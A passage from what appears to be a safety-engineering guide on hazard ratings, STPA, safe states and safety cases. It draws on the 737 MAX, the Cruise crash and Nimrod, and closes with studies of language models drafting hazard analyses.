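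In 2019 the American and German car-industry associations, AIAG and VDA, replaced the number in their joint FMEA handbook with an "action priority" of high, medium or low. Engineers look it up in a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. This is a smaller improvement than it sounds. The table rates both the cable and the hinge low, because the cable fault is rare and testing should catch it. If the team scores the cable 4 for occurrence, its priority jumps to high. The cart's team should therefore look at every fault that could kill someone, whatever its overall priority.

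Berger suggests using risk priority numbers to pick out the most critical results of an STPA. This would have the same problems, and the occurrence score would often be a guess.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an updated version of an older airliner, with larger engines that tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

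On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21° too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, and 157 people died.

Aircraft makers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A major failure may happen at most once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account of the Lion Air crash, Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. The rules require an FMEA and a fault tree only for the two highest classes, so Boeing did neither for this failure. Boeing also did not have to use both sensors for a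 function rated major. An FMEA would have had a row for a sensor that reads too high, which would have made the dependence on one sensor hard to miss.

Boeing rated the same failure as hazardous in the more extreme flying conditions that aircraft seldom enter. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes how Boeing met the stricter limit. It counted a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in such conditions at all. MCAS itself could then fail once in 10,000 hours and still satisfy the rule:

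1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million.

The panel objected that the first figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and was never meant for this purpose.

#### Three seconds to react

The "major" rating depended on how pilots were expected to respond. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing assumed pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls, promptly relieve the force on the control column by adjusting the stabilizer, and follow the emergency procedure they had memorised. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions and suggested one second for a pilot to recognise a problem and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27° per second, so in four seconds the stabilizer would move a little over 1°, which Boeing thought a pilot could handle.

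JATR found no studies to support these times. The three-second figure goes back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots closely. Test pilots, who know which fault is coming, were also instructed to wait that long before responding. A NASA study found that airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the problem.

A 2012 Boeing simulator test gave reason to doubt the "major" rating. One company pilot dealt with a runaway stabilizer in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the result catastrophic. The test did not directly contradict the rating, because it took place in a steep turn, which is harder to manage than ordinary flight. But an engineer asked at the time whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would be too slow. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737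 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, found the ten-second result in six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 but no sign that Boeing had told the FAA.

The simulator tests also left out the alerts pilots would face, because Boeing's testers moved the stabilizer directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. In a real aircraft, the false sensor reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off warnings that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not properly considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots.

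#### A stronger function under an old rating

At first, MCAS could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6°, and only at high speed. In March 2016, a year before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing extended the function to low speeds, where it could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5°.

This made the assumption about reaction time far more important. At 0.27° per second, MCAS would reach the old limit in about two seconds and stop before the pilot was expected to respond. It would take about nine seconds to reach the new limit, and the aircraft would become harder to control the longer the pilot delayed. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so the new limit was not necessarily four times as dangerous, but the earlier tests were no longer enough to rate the hazard.

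The official accounts disagree about whether Boeing rechecked the hazard after the change. The NTSB reports that pilots reassessed it in a simulator and kept the same rating, but the KNKT says no simulator test ever included the full 2.5°. Boeing briefed FAA flight-test staff about the new limit but did not update the stabilizer's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about it.

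Boeing's engineers and test pilots had also discussed repeated activations and judged several to be no worse than one, because they expected the pilot to undo each movement completely. But MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot stopped adjusting the stabilizer. The stabilizer could move only 4.2° nose-down, so two uncorrected activations of 2.5° were enough to move it to its limit.

The recordings from Lion Air 610 show that a pilot can react quickly without correctly diagnosing the fault, a distinction Boeing had overlooked. The captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, faster than Boeing had assumed, but he didn't adjust the stabilizer until MCAS had been moving it for ten seconds. He later handed control to the first officer, whose adjustments were too small, and the force needed on the column rose to 103 pounds, above the legal limit of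 75. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely by switching off the stabilizer's motor, but they needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to work out what was happening.

The low rating also kept Boeing from discovering that it was too low. Boeing rated the failure as only major because it trusted the pilots to handle it, and that rating did not require anyone to trace the effects of a bad sensor reading in the cockpit and see what the pilots would face. The first two safety issues listed in the FAA's review of the redesigned aircraft were the single sensor and the repeated commands (FAA, 2021).

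The cart's C2 rating could go out of date in the same way. If the fleet server raises the top speed from 6 to 10 km/h, a pedestrian four metres ahead has 1.4 seconds to move instead of 2.4, and the cart hits with almost three times the energy. The team should write the speed next to the rating, so that whoever changes one has to reconsider the other.

### How far raters agree

Ratings are of little use if careful people rate the same danger very differently. One of Boeing's two simulator pilots could manage a condition that was catastrophic for the other. The two hospital FMEA teams and the seven *Farsight* raters also disagreed widely. None of these cases involved engineers using ISO 26262, and people may well agree more about a brake failure than about the side effects of an email summariser, but even small differences are enough to cause trouble.

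Suppose one engineer scores a fault 4 on all three FMEA scales and another scores it 6. The first gets 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and the second gets 216. The car standard is just as sensitive to differences in judgment. An engineer who chooses S3, E4 and C3 gets level D, the strictest. A colleague who is one step more optimistic on each rating chooses S2, E3 and C2 and gets level A.

It is better for people to rate each danger alone and then explain their largest differences to one another than to average their scores, which would hide the disagreement. If one engineer chose C2 because she pictured a commuter and another chose C3 because he pictured a toddler, the danger needs two entries. If they pictured the same person and still disagree, they need an experiment to settle the rating.

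### Whether to put probabilities on software

Standards for safety-critical software generally don't limit how often it may fail. Aviation rules limit the failure rate of an aircraft's systems, but DO-178C, the industry's software standard, instead sets levels of rigour, and engineers must do more reviews and testing at higher levels. ISO 26262 similarly sets target rates for random hardware faults but not for programming errors. One reason is that no practical amount of testing could confirm a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours.

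Rigorous development makes software more likely to match its requirements, but does much less to make those requirements safe. The cart's engineers could follow every step for level C and still correctly implement the rule that ignores any object seen for less than half a second. No one knows how many accidents a higher level prevents, either, so a manager can't use the levels to compare a month of extra software testing with better brakes.

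Leveson's alternative is to rate each scenario by the strength of its controls, which would at least avoid invented figures like those for the Therac-25. Defenders of quantified risk reply that a company with a limited budget always compares likelihoods, and that refusing to write them down only hides the guesses. They also distrust categories, and the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that a matrix of likelihood and severity categories can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

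Both sides can find support in the 737 MAX. From the single failure in the Lion Air accident, KNKT estimated that the sensors failed about once in a million hours. The older 737 fleet had only 25 false stall warnings, mostly from these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one in 10 million. Both rates were comfortably within the limit for a major failure, so checking them against that limit would not have revealed the danger. But the numerical rule would have worked if Boeing had rated the failure as hazardous, because the limit of one in 10 million would normally have meant using two sensors.

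Leveson's alternative of judging the controls might have failed too, because the main control over a false activation was the pilot, and Boeing thought that control was strong. Judging controls helps only if the team rates a person's reaction as weaker than a safeguard built into the machine. JATR similarly calls for designers to remove hazards where they can and to rely on pilots as little as possible.

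Much of the disagreement disappears once engineers separate the software errors they know about from those they don't. The half-second rule, a known error, will do the wrong thing every time a child steps out at the wrong distance, so the team can count how often people step out at that distance instead of estimating a failure rate for the software.

The rule matters when someone steps out between 0.7 and 1.5 metres ahead, where the cart could have stopped in time without the delay. Suppose trials show that this happens once in 2,000 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 carts, each working ten hours a day, would meet the situation five times a day. The carts would hit someone every two days if 90% of people jumped clear, and every 20 days even if 99% did. The trial figure is invented, but a real one could be wrong by a factor of ten and this hazard would still be near the top of the list.

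The team cannot count errors that nobody has found, so it has to assume that the software will sometimes fail to brake and give priority to the places where nothing else would protect the pedestrian.

A team can fix some hazards without rating them first, because the repair would cost less than the meeting to rate them. One example is adding a clip to hold the loose sensor cable in place.

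## Turning findings into design limits, safe states and tests

A clip will hold the sensor cable in place, but it won't make the software brake when only one sensor detects a toddler. For dangers like this, the team has to specify the cart's behavior precisely enough for one person to build it and another to test it.

### From an unsafe command to a test

One entry in the STPA table reads, "The on-board software does not give the brake command while a person is in the cart's path." The corresponding safety constraint is that the software must brake for a person in the path. Engineers can't test this constraint until a requirement specifies how soon and how hard the cart must brake.

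| Step | Label | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | H-1 | The cart moves towards a person or obstacle closer than its stopping distance |
| Unsafe command | U-1 | The software does not brake while a person is in the path |
| Safety constraint | C-1 | The software must brake for a person in the path, early enough to stop short wherever the brakes make that possible |
| Requirement | R-1 | The brakes start to act within 0.6 seconds of either sensor detecting a person |
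| Requirement | R-2 | On dry pavement, the brakes slow the cart by at least 2 metres per second every second |
| Test | T-1 | A dummy moves into the path 1.8 metres ahead of a cart travelling at 6 km/h, and the cart stops without touching it |

The team should repeat the test under harder conditions taken from the loss scenarios, with a dummy so short that only the lower sensor detects it, and again while the motor controller has old drive commands waiting. One successful run proves little, but 59 in a row would be fairly good evidence that the cart fails less than one time in 20, at least with dummies. The arithmetic is the same as for the 29 volunteers.

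The labels let an engineer follow the links in both directions. If someone proposes changing "either sensor" in R-1 to "both sensors" to reduce false stops, the engineer can trace R-1 back to U-1 and its scenarios, including the one with the toddler. If T-1 fails after a software update, the same link shows which hazard has returned. The labels also make it easy to spot a constraint that has no test.

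### How far the cart travels before it stops

The distance of 1.8 metres in T-1 comes from a short calculation. At 6 km/h the cart covers 1.67 metres per second. It travels at full speed until the brakes act, then slows down:

- before braking: 1.67 × 0.6 = 1.0 metre
- while braking: 1.67² / (2 × 2) = 0.7 metres

It therefore needs about 1.7 metres to stop. The filter for blowing leaves causes 0.5 seconds of the delay, and the computer and brakes cause the other 0.1 seconds.

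If the queue in the motor controller stretches the delay to 1.5 seconds, the cart travels 2.5 metres before the brakes act and needs about 3.2 metres in all to stop, nearly double the distance it needs without the extra delay. The brakes work as well as before, so a mechanic who tested only them would find nothing wrong.

The team can make up for a longer delay by reducing the cart's speed. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the cart can still stop within 1.7 metres if it travels no faster than about 3.5 km/h. With the normal delay, but on wet leaves that halve the braking force, the limit is about 4.8 km/h. The team could therefore require the software to measure its own delay and slow the cart when the delay grows.

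A cart that passes T-1 will still hit someone who steps out one metre ahead. Without the leaf filter it would stop in about 0.9 metres, but it would also stop for every leaf. A compromise is to brake at half strength as soon as anything appears and at full strength if the object is still there half a second later. The cart then stops in about 1.2 metres and slows only briefly for a leaf. No braking rule is enough for someone who steps out half a metre ahead, so the team needs other measures.

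### Which measures to try first

Safety engineers generally try measures in the order below and move down the list only for the danger that remains.

| Measure | Example on the cart | What has to go right at the moment of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Choose a route that doesn't cross the tram line | Nothing |
| Limit speed or force | Travel at 3 km/h past the school | The limit holds |
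| Add an independent guard | Fit a bumper switch that cuts the motor without using the software | The switch works, and soon enough |
| Warn people | Sound a chime before moving off | The person hears it, understands it and has time to move |
| Train people | Teach operators to check how old an image is before steering | The operator remembers, even when busy |

The measures are in this order mainly because each step down relies on more things going right, as the right-hand column shows. Those near the top also protect people from causes that nobody has thought of. Halving the cart's speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter, whether mud, a thief or an undiscovered software error causes it. The Therac-20's protective circuits also worked this way, stopping the beam after an editing error that its makers didn't know about.

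A warning can be useless to the person who receives it, as "Malfunction 54" was to the operator in Tyler. Training reaches only people the company can train, which excludes pedestrians. Both are still tempting because they are cheap and leave the design alone.

The team should use judgement in applying the order. The cart takes 4.8 seconds to cross an 8-metre road at 6 km/h, but 9.6 seconds at 3 km/h. The lower speed limit makes the pavement safer but makes traffic more likely to start moving while the cart is still on the crossing, so the team should apply that limit only on pavements.

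### When stopping is dangerous

A safe state is a harmless condition the product can enter when something is wrong. For most machines on the ground, engineers choose a standstill. An emergency stop button usually stops the machine by cutting power to its moving parts, ideally through a circuit that doesn't depend on the main software.

On a tram track, a standstill is one of the worst states for the cart because a tram can't steer round it. A tram travelling at 40 km/h needs about 48 metres to stop if its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and it brakes as hard as the cart does. Passengers standing inside may fall. Brakes that lock when the power fails will keep the cart from rolling downhill, but they will also prevent a passer-by from pushing it off the rails, so the cart needs a release lever that a stranger can find.

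The right response therefore depends on what is wrong and where the cart is.

| What is wrong | Where the cart is | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's signal drops | On a crossing or tram track | Finish crossing, then stop |
| One sensor sends no readings | On the pavement | Stop at the side, leave room for a wheelchair and make a sound |
| Both sensors send no readings | On a tram track | Stop and alert the operator, who calls the tram company |
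| The cart has touched something | Anywhere | Stay still until a person has checked around and underneath it |

The third response is poor, but letting the cart move without sensing its surroundings could be worse. The better protection is a constraint that the cart must not start across the track unless both sensors work and there is space for it on the far side.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, also notes that stopping a factory robot partway through an action can create a new danger. The article recommends withdrawing a robot's permission to act at random moments and comparing its behaviour with the plan that engineers approved. For the cart, testers would send the stop command at random points along the route, including in the middle of a closed road. Tests that always begin with the cart on an empty pavement would not reveal the danger of stopping partway.

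#### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A two-legged robot cannot stand still safely without power, because it has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. If a 60 kg robot collapses and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, nearly seven times the energy of the cart at full speed. Pressing the emergency stop to protect someone beside the robot could drop it on them. Designers can have the robot kneel before it cuts its own power, but this takes time and requires working legs and software. They can also keep people out of reach of a fall, which is practical in a warehouse but much less so in a kitchen.

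Safety standards have not caught up with these machines. IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional body, found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still. The IEEE group wants ways to measure and test stability, and standards for how a robot should behave when it falls, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. According to the proposal for a new international standard, which the British standards body BSI published, no ISO safety standard for such robots existed or was in development.

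That standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in June 2026. According to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the draft covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, including ones with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. It applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A company that sells a walking robot for homes will therefore get little direct help from it, even after publication.

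### The Cruise accident of October 2023

The robotaxi company Cruise programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions. On the night of 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, one of them did this with a woman trapped underneath. Cruise (2024) released an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

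When the lights changed, a Cruise car with no one inside set off across a junction beside a Nissan with a human driver. On the far side, a pedestrian stepped onto the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. As she walked through the Cruise car's lane, its software predicted that she would be clear in time, and the car accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was still in the lane. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that the Cruise car's acceleration may have broken a Californian rule requiring drivers to slow down for people on a crossing.

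The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h without braking, and its driver later fled. The Cruise software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path. She tumbled over the Nissan and landed about 6.5 metres in front of the Cruise car, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. By then the software was recognising her as a person only intermittently. The car braked a quarter of a second before the impact, because the software detected something in the road, and hit her at about 30 km/h.

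| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits her, but the software registers a collision on the car's side |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The software detects that one rear wheel is turning out of step and orders a stop |
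| 8.8 | The car stops about 6 metres from where it first halted |

The car started moving again because its software was wrong about two things. The software used its last tracking data from before the impact to work out where the collision had happened. The car's own body hid most of the woman from the laser sensors, which could detect only her raised leg, out to one side, so the software placed her beside the car. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision, but for this one it started to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane labelled wrongly, so the software kept looking for a better place to stop. If the software had been right about either thing, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

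Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. A side camera showed the woman's legs the whole time, but the software never identified them. The car stopped because her body was interfering with a wheel, which the software treated as a problem with the car. Otherwise the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

Koopman argues that the car had time to stop before the first impact, while Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman's argument is better supported, because Exponent's own calculation shows that a brake command 0.78 seconds before the impact would have been early enough, and the Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before it. To stop in time, the car would have needed a rule to brake when a person is hit in the next lane, which Cruise hadn't given it.

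The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that the term means only a stable stop, with no guarantee that the risk is minimal. He suggests that Cruise may have favoured pulling over because its stranded cars had drawn fierce criticism for blocking traffic. That is a guess about motive, but the danger of blocking traffic did conflict with the danger of moving after a collision. The software waited a twentieth of a second. Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for a remote assistant after any collision, and not move until the position of everyone nearby is known, including anyone who might be under it.

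Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers a software recall on 950 cars and states that the update would have kept the car stationary. The update changed how the software responds after a collision, but it did not address the failure to brake when the Nissan hit someone.

Cruise handled the aftermath badly. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. At those meetings Cruise relied on a video to show the dragging, and in several of them a poor internet connection interfered with the video. Nobody from Cruise described the dragging to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles or the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, and the company's one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA also left it out. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

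Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Cruise's later admission is stronger evidence of intent. The company accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2024, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed its investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

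The cart has the same blind spot as the Cruise car, because both of its sensors face forward and neither covers the ground beneath it. The rule that it must stay still after touching something needs a separate test, in which the team wedges a dummy under the front edge and checks that the wheels don't turn. The software will not always detect the contact, so a second safeguard could cut the motor whenever the wheels need more force than usual to turn. A similar signal eventually stopped the Cruise car, and the woman would have been spared some of her injuries if the software had responded to it sooner.

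### Arguing that the product is safe

Before the carts can go into service, the company may have to convince a regulator or city council that they are safe enough. It can do this with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. The practice began in the British nuclear industry in the 1950s, and new defence, nuclear and rail systems in the UK now need a safety case for approval.

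The main claim in the cart's safety case might be that the cart is acceptably safe on one named route, in daylight, at up to 6 km/h. A claim for each hazard would support it. For H-1, the team would argue that the cart stops within 1.7 metres on dry pavement, citing the results of T-1 as evidence and the delay of 0.6 seconds as an assumption. The team should also state that the cart can't stop for someone who steps out closer than that, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The company has to keep the case up to date once the carts are in use.

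#### The Nimrod

The best-known criticism of safety cases is *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which examined why a recent safety case had not prevented the loss of a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in Nimrod XV230 as it flew over Afghanistan. The fuel caught fire and the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The pipe could reach 400 degrees, and for decades the design had allowed leaking fuel to touch it.

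Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod review, summarised its findings in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The Ministry of Defence had paid the aircraft's manufacturer several hundred thousand pounds to write the safety case. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base helped to write it, and few people there knew it existed. The people responsible signed it off during a slide presentation. About 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, had not been properly dealt with. It also did not address the lack of fire protection in the compartment where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

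Haddon-Cave argues that military safety cases had become self-fulfilling, because their writers set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be. A team that expects to find an aircraft safe can treat decades of flying as proof and give too little thought to the leaks that occurred during those years. Leveson adds that timing makes this worse, because once most of a design is finished, finding a serious problem could ruin the project, so everyone is under pressure not to find one.

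He still considered safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, but recommended renaming them "risk cases" to discourage writers from assuming safety. He wanted them to be short, and wanted the organisation that runs the equipment to write them with the people who fly and repair it. He also endorsed advice from two York University specialists that a case should argue that the risks are under control rather than that the system is safe.

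Three more York researchers, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), reply more fully in *Safety Cases*. They reject some objections as mistaken, such as the idea that teams only write a safety case at the end of a project. Methods from the 1990s already called for writing it alongside the design. But they accept that confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what supports one's existing view, is a credible danger. They also concede that the evidence for safety cases is poor, mostly interviews, literature reviews and accounts of individual projects. This concession is more persuasive because York helped to develop the method.

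Habli and colleagues prefer comparing safety cases with alternatives, such as detailed rules for each industry, to asking whether safety cases work in isolation. This is reasonable, since few safety methods have better evidence behind them. The lack of evidence also means that nobody can yet tell a company whether a month spent on a safety case would prevent more injuries than a month of extra testing. The Nimrod disaster shows that a bad safety case can give false comfort, but we can't learn from one disaster how often good ones have helped engineers find a danger in time.

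Renaming the document would not by itself change how people write it. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a British government review, still recommended that nuclear companies write safety cases for their own use rather than as a paper exercise for regulators. A more direct remedy is to give someone the job of proving the case wrong, with enough time and access to the product to do it. On the cart, that person could start with the 0.6-second delay. If the team measured it only on carts that had just been switched on, nobody would know whether the queue in the motor controller grows after eight hours on the road.

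## Using language models to draft the analysis

Much of the work behind a safety case is filling in tables, and a language model can fill one in minutes. The cart's engineers could give it a description of the cart and get back a table that looks much like their own STPA table. The quality of such a table is harder to judge, because most researchers have measured how complete or expert the text looks, and few have checked which real dangers it leaves out.

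### From conversations to slots

In the first trials, researchers held conversations with a language model. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, asked ChatGPT for possible causes of hazards in three increasingly complex versions of a simple system. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, reports that about 64% of the answers contained something useful. Qi and colleagues tried using ChatGPT for STPA. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, automated as much of a risk assessment for self-driving vehicles as they could, but still considered expert review crucial.

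Thomas (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, had a worse experience. He gave ChatGPT the *STPA Handbook* and asked for the hazards of a communications satellite. The first answers listed faulty parts, the same mistake as "brake failure" in the cart's first draft. After two hours and 22 rounds of correction, he had two acceptable hazards, which someone who has just learned STPA could write in 10 to 20 minutes. Thomas used plain prompts and a model that is now far out of date. But he noticed that the wrong answers would look reasonable to anyone without STPA training, and better writing makes wrong answers more convincing.

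Newer tools leave less to the model. With the one that Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) describe in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, an analysis of the cart would go like this:

1. An engineer writes a description of the cart and lists its commands.
2. The model proposes losses, hazards and a control structure.
3. Ordinary software creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action.
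4. The model fills each slot with an unsafe action or a reason why none applies, then writes a safety constraint for each unsafe action.
5. Eight automatic checks look for faults such as missing links, unknown standards and vague words like "adequate".
6. An engineer reviews the result. The software won't produce a PDF or send an email until the errors are gone or the engineer has written down a reason for overriding them.

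The cart would get 36 slots instead of 32, because both the on-board software and the remote operator can unlock the lid. The model can't skip a slot, which is an improvement on a conversation. But only commands in the control structure get slots. The cart's table left out "lock lid" and "resume", and if the model left them out too, every slot would be full and nobody would see a gap.

A full slot may also contain nothing of value. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 filled all 156 slots and never answered that a type of unsafe action didn't apply. Two of the 32 cells in the cart's table are "not applicable", so the model may have invented dangers to fill some of the slots. DeepSeek-V3 returned eight answers that the tool couldn't read and entered as "not applicable". The tool keeps a record of this, but an engineer who reads only the table could mistake a broken answer for a judgement that there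 is no danger.

The automatic checks mostly concern wording. The requirement "The cart shall stop within 5 metres of detecting a person" would pass because it has a measurable condition, although 5 metres is nearly three times the distance the cart needs.

### Running STPA on the tool itself

Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to their own tool. Its controllers include the model, the automatic checks and the engineer, and one of its unsafe actions is sending out a report that still contains errors. This analysis gave them eight rules for running the tool, such as recording which version of the model wrote each entry. Another 21 rules govern the model's writing. For example, it must cover all four types of unsafe action, invent no standards and make every constraint testable. In the paper's introduction, they say that all 29 rules came from the STPA, but when they describe the method,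 they say this only about the eight.

Tetteh and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 analyse the tool to see whether a model would arrive at the same rules. A keyword search of the output found 18 of the 21 writing rules and all eight of the others. This is weak evidence, because the prompt already contained the rules. With two weaker models, the search found six of those eight when the prompt contained no rules and only three when it contained all of them. An earlier trial had suggested that the full set of rules produced the most matches, but they reported that this effect disappeared when they repeated the trial under fixed settings.

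Their better experiment used 20 prompts, each written to provoke a particular fault, such as a made-up citation or an overconfident verdict. They scored each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (fully safe). The average was 1.03 without rules and 1.85 with the 21 writing rules, and the share of fully safe answers rose from 10% to 80%. A general list of principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models made almost no difference, and adding the eight rules for running the tool also made almost none.

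The experiment is good evidence that specific instructions change what a model writes, but the same researchers wrote the rules and the scoring guide, and no practising safety engineer scored the answers independently. A model could get full marks on all 20 prompts and still miss a hazard such as a child riding on the cart's lid.

Tetteh and colleagues also had models from five companies analyse a car's emergency braking, a drug pump and a drone's automatic landing. The average number of unsafe actions per system ranged from 45 for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4. The software creates four slots for each command, and every total published for a single run is a multiple of four, so the totals probably count slots. If so, GPT-4o listed about 11 commands per system and Claude about 46, and much of the difference may come from how finely each model divided up the same machine rather than from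 how many dangers it found. Nobody checked how many of the 183 entries were real dangers, or what the shorter lists missed.

It isn't clear how far two models agree, because the answer depends on how their outputs are compared. A program paired 22% of the unsafe actions they identified when it matched them by shared words, and 75% when it compared their meaning.

### Model output beside expert analyses

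Comparing a model's output with an expert's is a stronger test, but the result depends heavily on what the researchers compare. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same diagram of pipes and instruments. All four produced worksheets that scored above 86% for similarity to one written by experts, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even if 37% of them were valid, an engineer would keep about 13 and have to read and reject the other 21.

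A wrong scenario can score well for similarity because it uses the right vocabulary. "The brake command arrives late because the mobile network is busy" resembles several real entries for the cart but is wrong because the brake command never leaves the cart. The models in the HAZOP study also relied too much on procedures as safeguards.

Other comparisons had similar results. Siddique cites a 2024 trial in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT wrote for an STPA. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone, didn't follow up their own earlier answers, which is a serious weakness in STPA because each step uses the results of the one before. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* reports that a workflow with fixed checkpoints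 identified hazards better than a plain chatbot and took less expert time than workshops, but was less complete than the work of experts alone.

Models do better when the answer is already in the documents. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, report 92% accuracy in identifying signals and classifying components from diagrams of car systems, and 70% to 90% for the FMEA scores. The models were poor at devising new ways to detect a fault. *Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly* reports a hazard recall of 92 for GPT-4.1 on taking apart electric-car batteries when the model could consult reference material. As in the Stuttgart experiment, hazards missing from the comparison list don't affect that score.

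#### Rating 1,000 car hazards

The largest comparison, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tests ratings as well as descriptions. It tested nine models on 1,000 of its 3,000 cases, which come from real car projects and all involve a car that drives forward when it shouldn't. Another model scored the descriptions against those of certified engineers. GPT-5.4-mini got 0.97 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, 0.63 for the physical consequence and 0.20 for the chain of events leading to the collision. No model did noticeably better on the chain of events.

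Wu and colleagues conclude that models often write plausible accounts of hazards, but 0.20 is a poor score for the part designers need most. Some of the low scores may understate the models' performance. In one published example, the car is going downhill in the engineers' account, but the scenario as printed doesn't include a slope.

The models were also poor at assigning the A-to-D safety level. The best got 53% right. On a measure that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones, none scored above 0.26 out of 1. The engineers who reviewed the cases had agreed on about 90% of the entries before settling their differences. A program with a few fixed rules rated controllability better than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

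In one case a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing. The engineers thought almost any driver could avoid her and chose C1. The model chose C3, which raised the level from B to D and would have created a lot of unnecessary work. Rating a hazard too low is more dangerous. Of the cases engineers had placed at level A, B or C, the models dismissed 15% as needing only ordinary quality control. When the prompt told them to write out their reasoning first, they dismissed 41%, so a longer explanation is no reason to trust a rating.

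### Cheap drafts and narrower thinking

Supporters argue that a model can be useful even if it is wrong most of the time. In the HAZOP study, the cheapest model cost about one cent per worksheet. An hour spent rejecting 21 bad scenarios is worthwhile if the engineer also finds one that would have killed somebody. Human teams also produce bad analyses. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, audited a US government project whose talented engineers had no STPA training and no experienced facilitator. The project scored zero on 57 of 70 items on a checklist drawn from the industry standard for STPA. However, the standard came out only in March 2025, too late to guide the whole project, which lasted several years.

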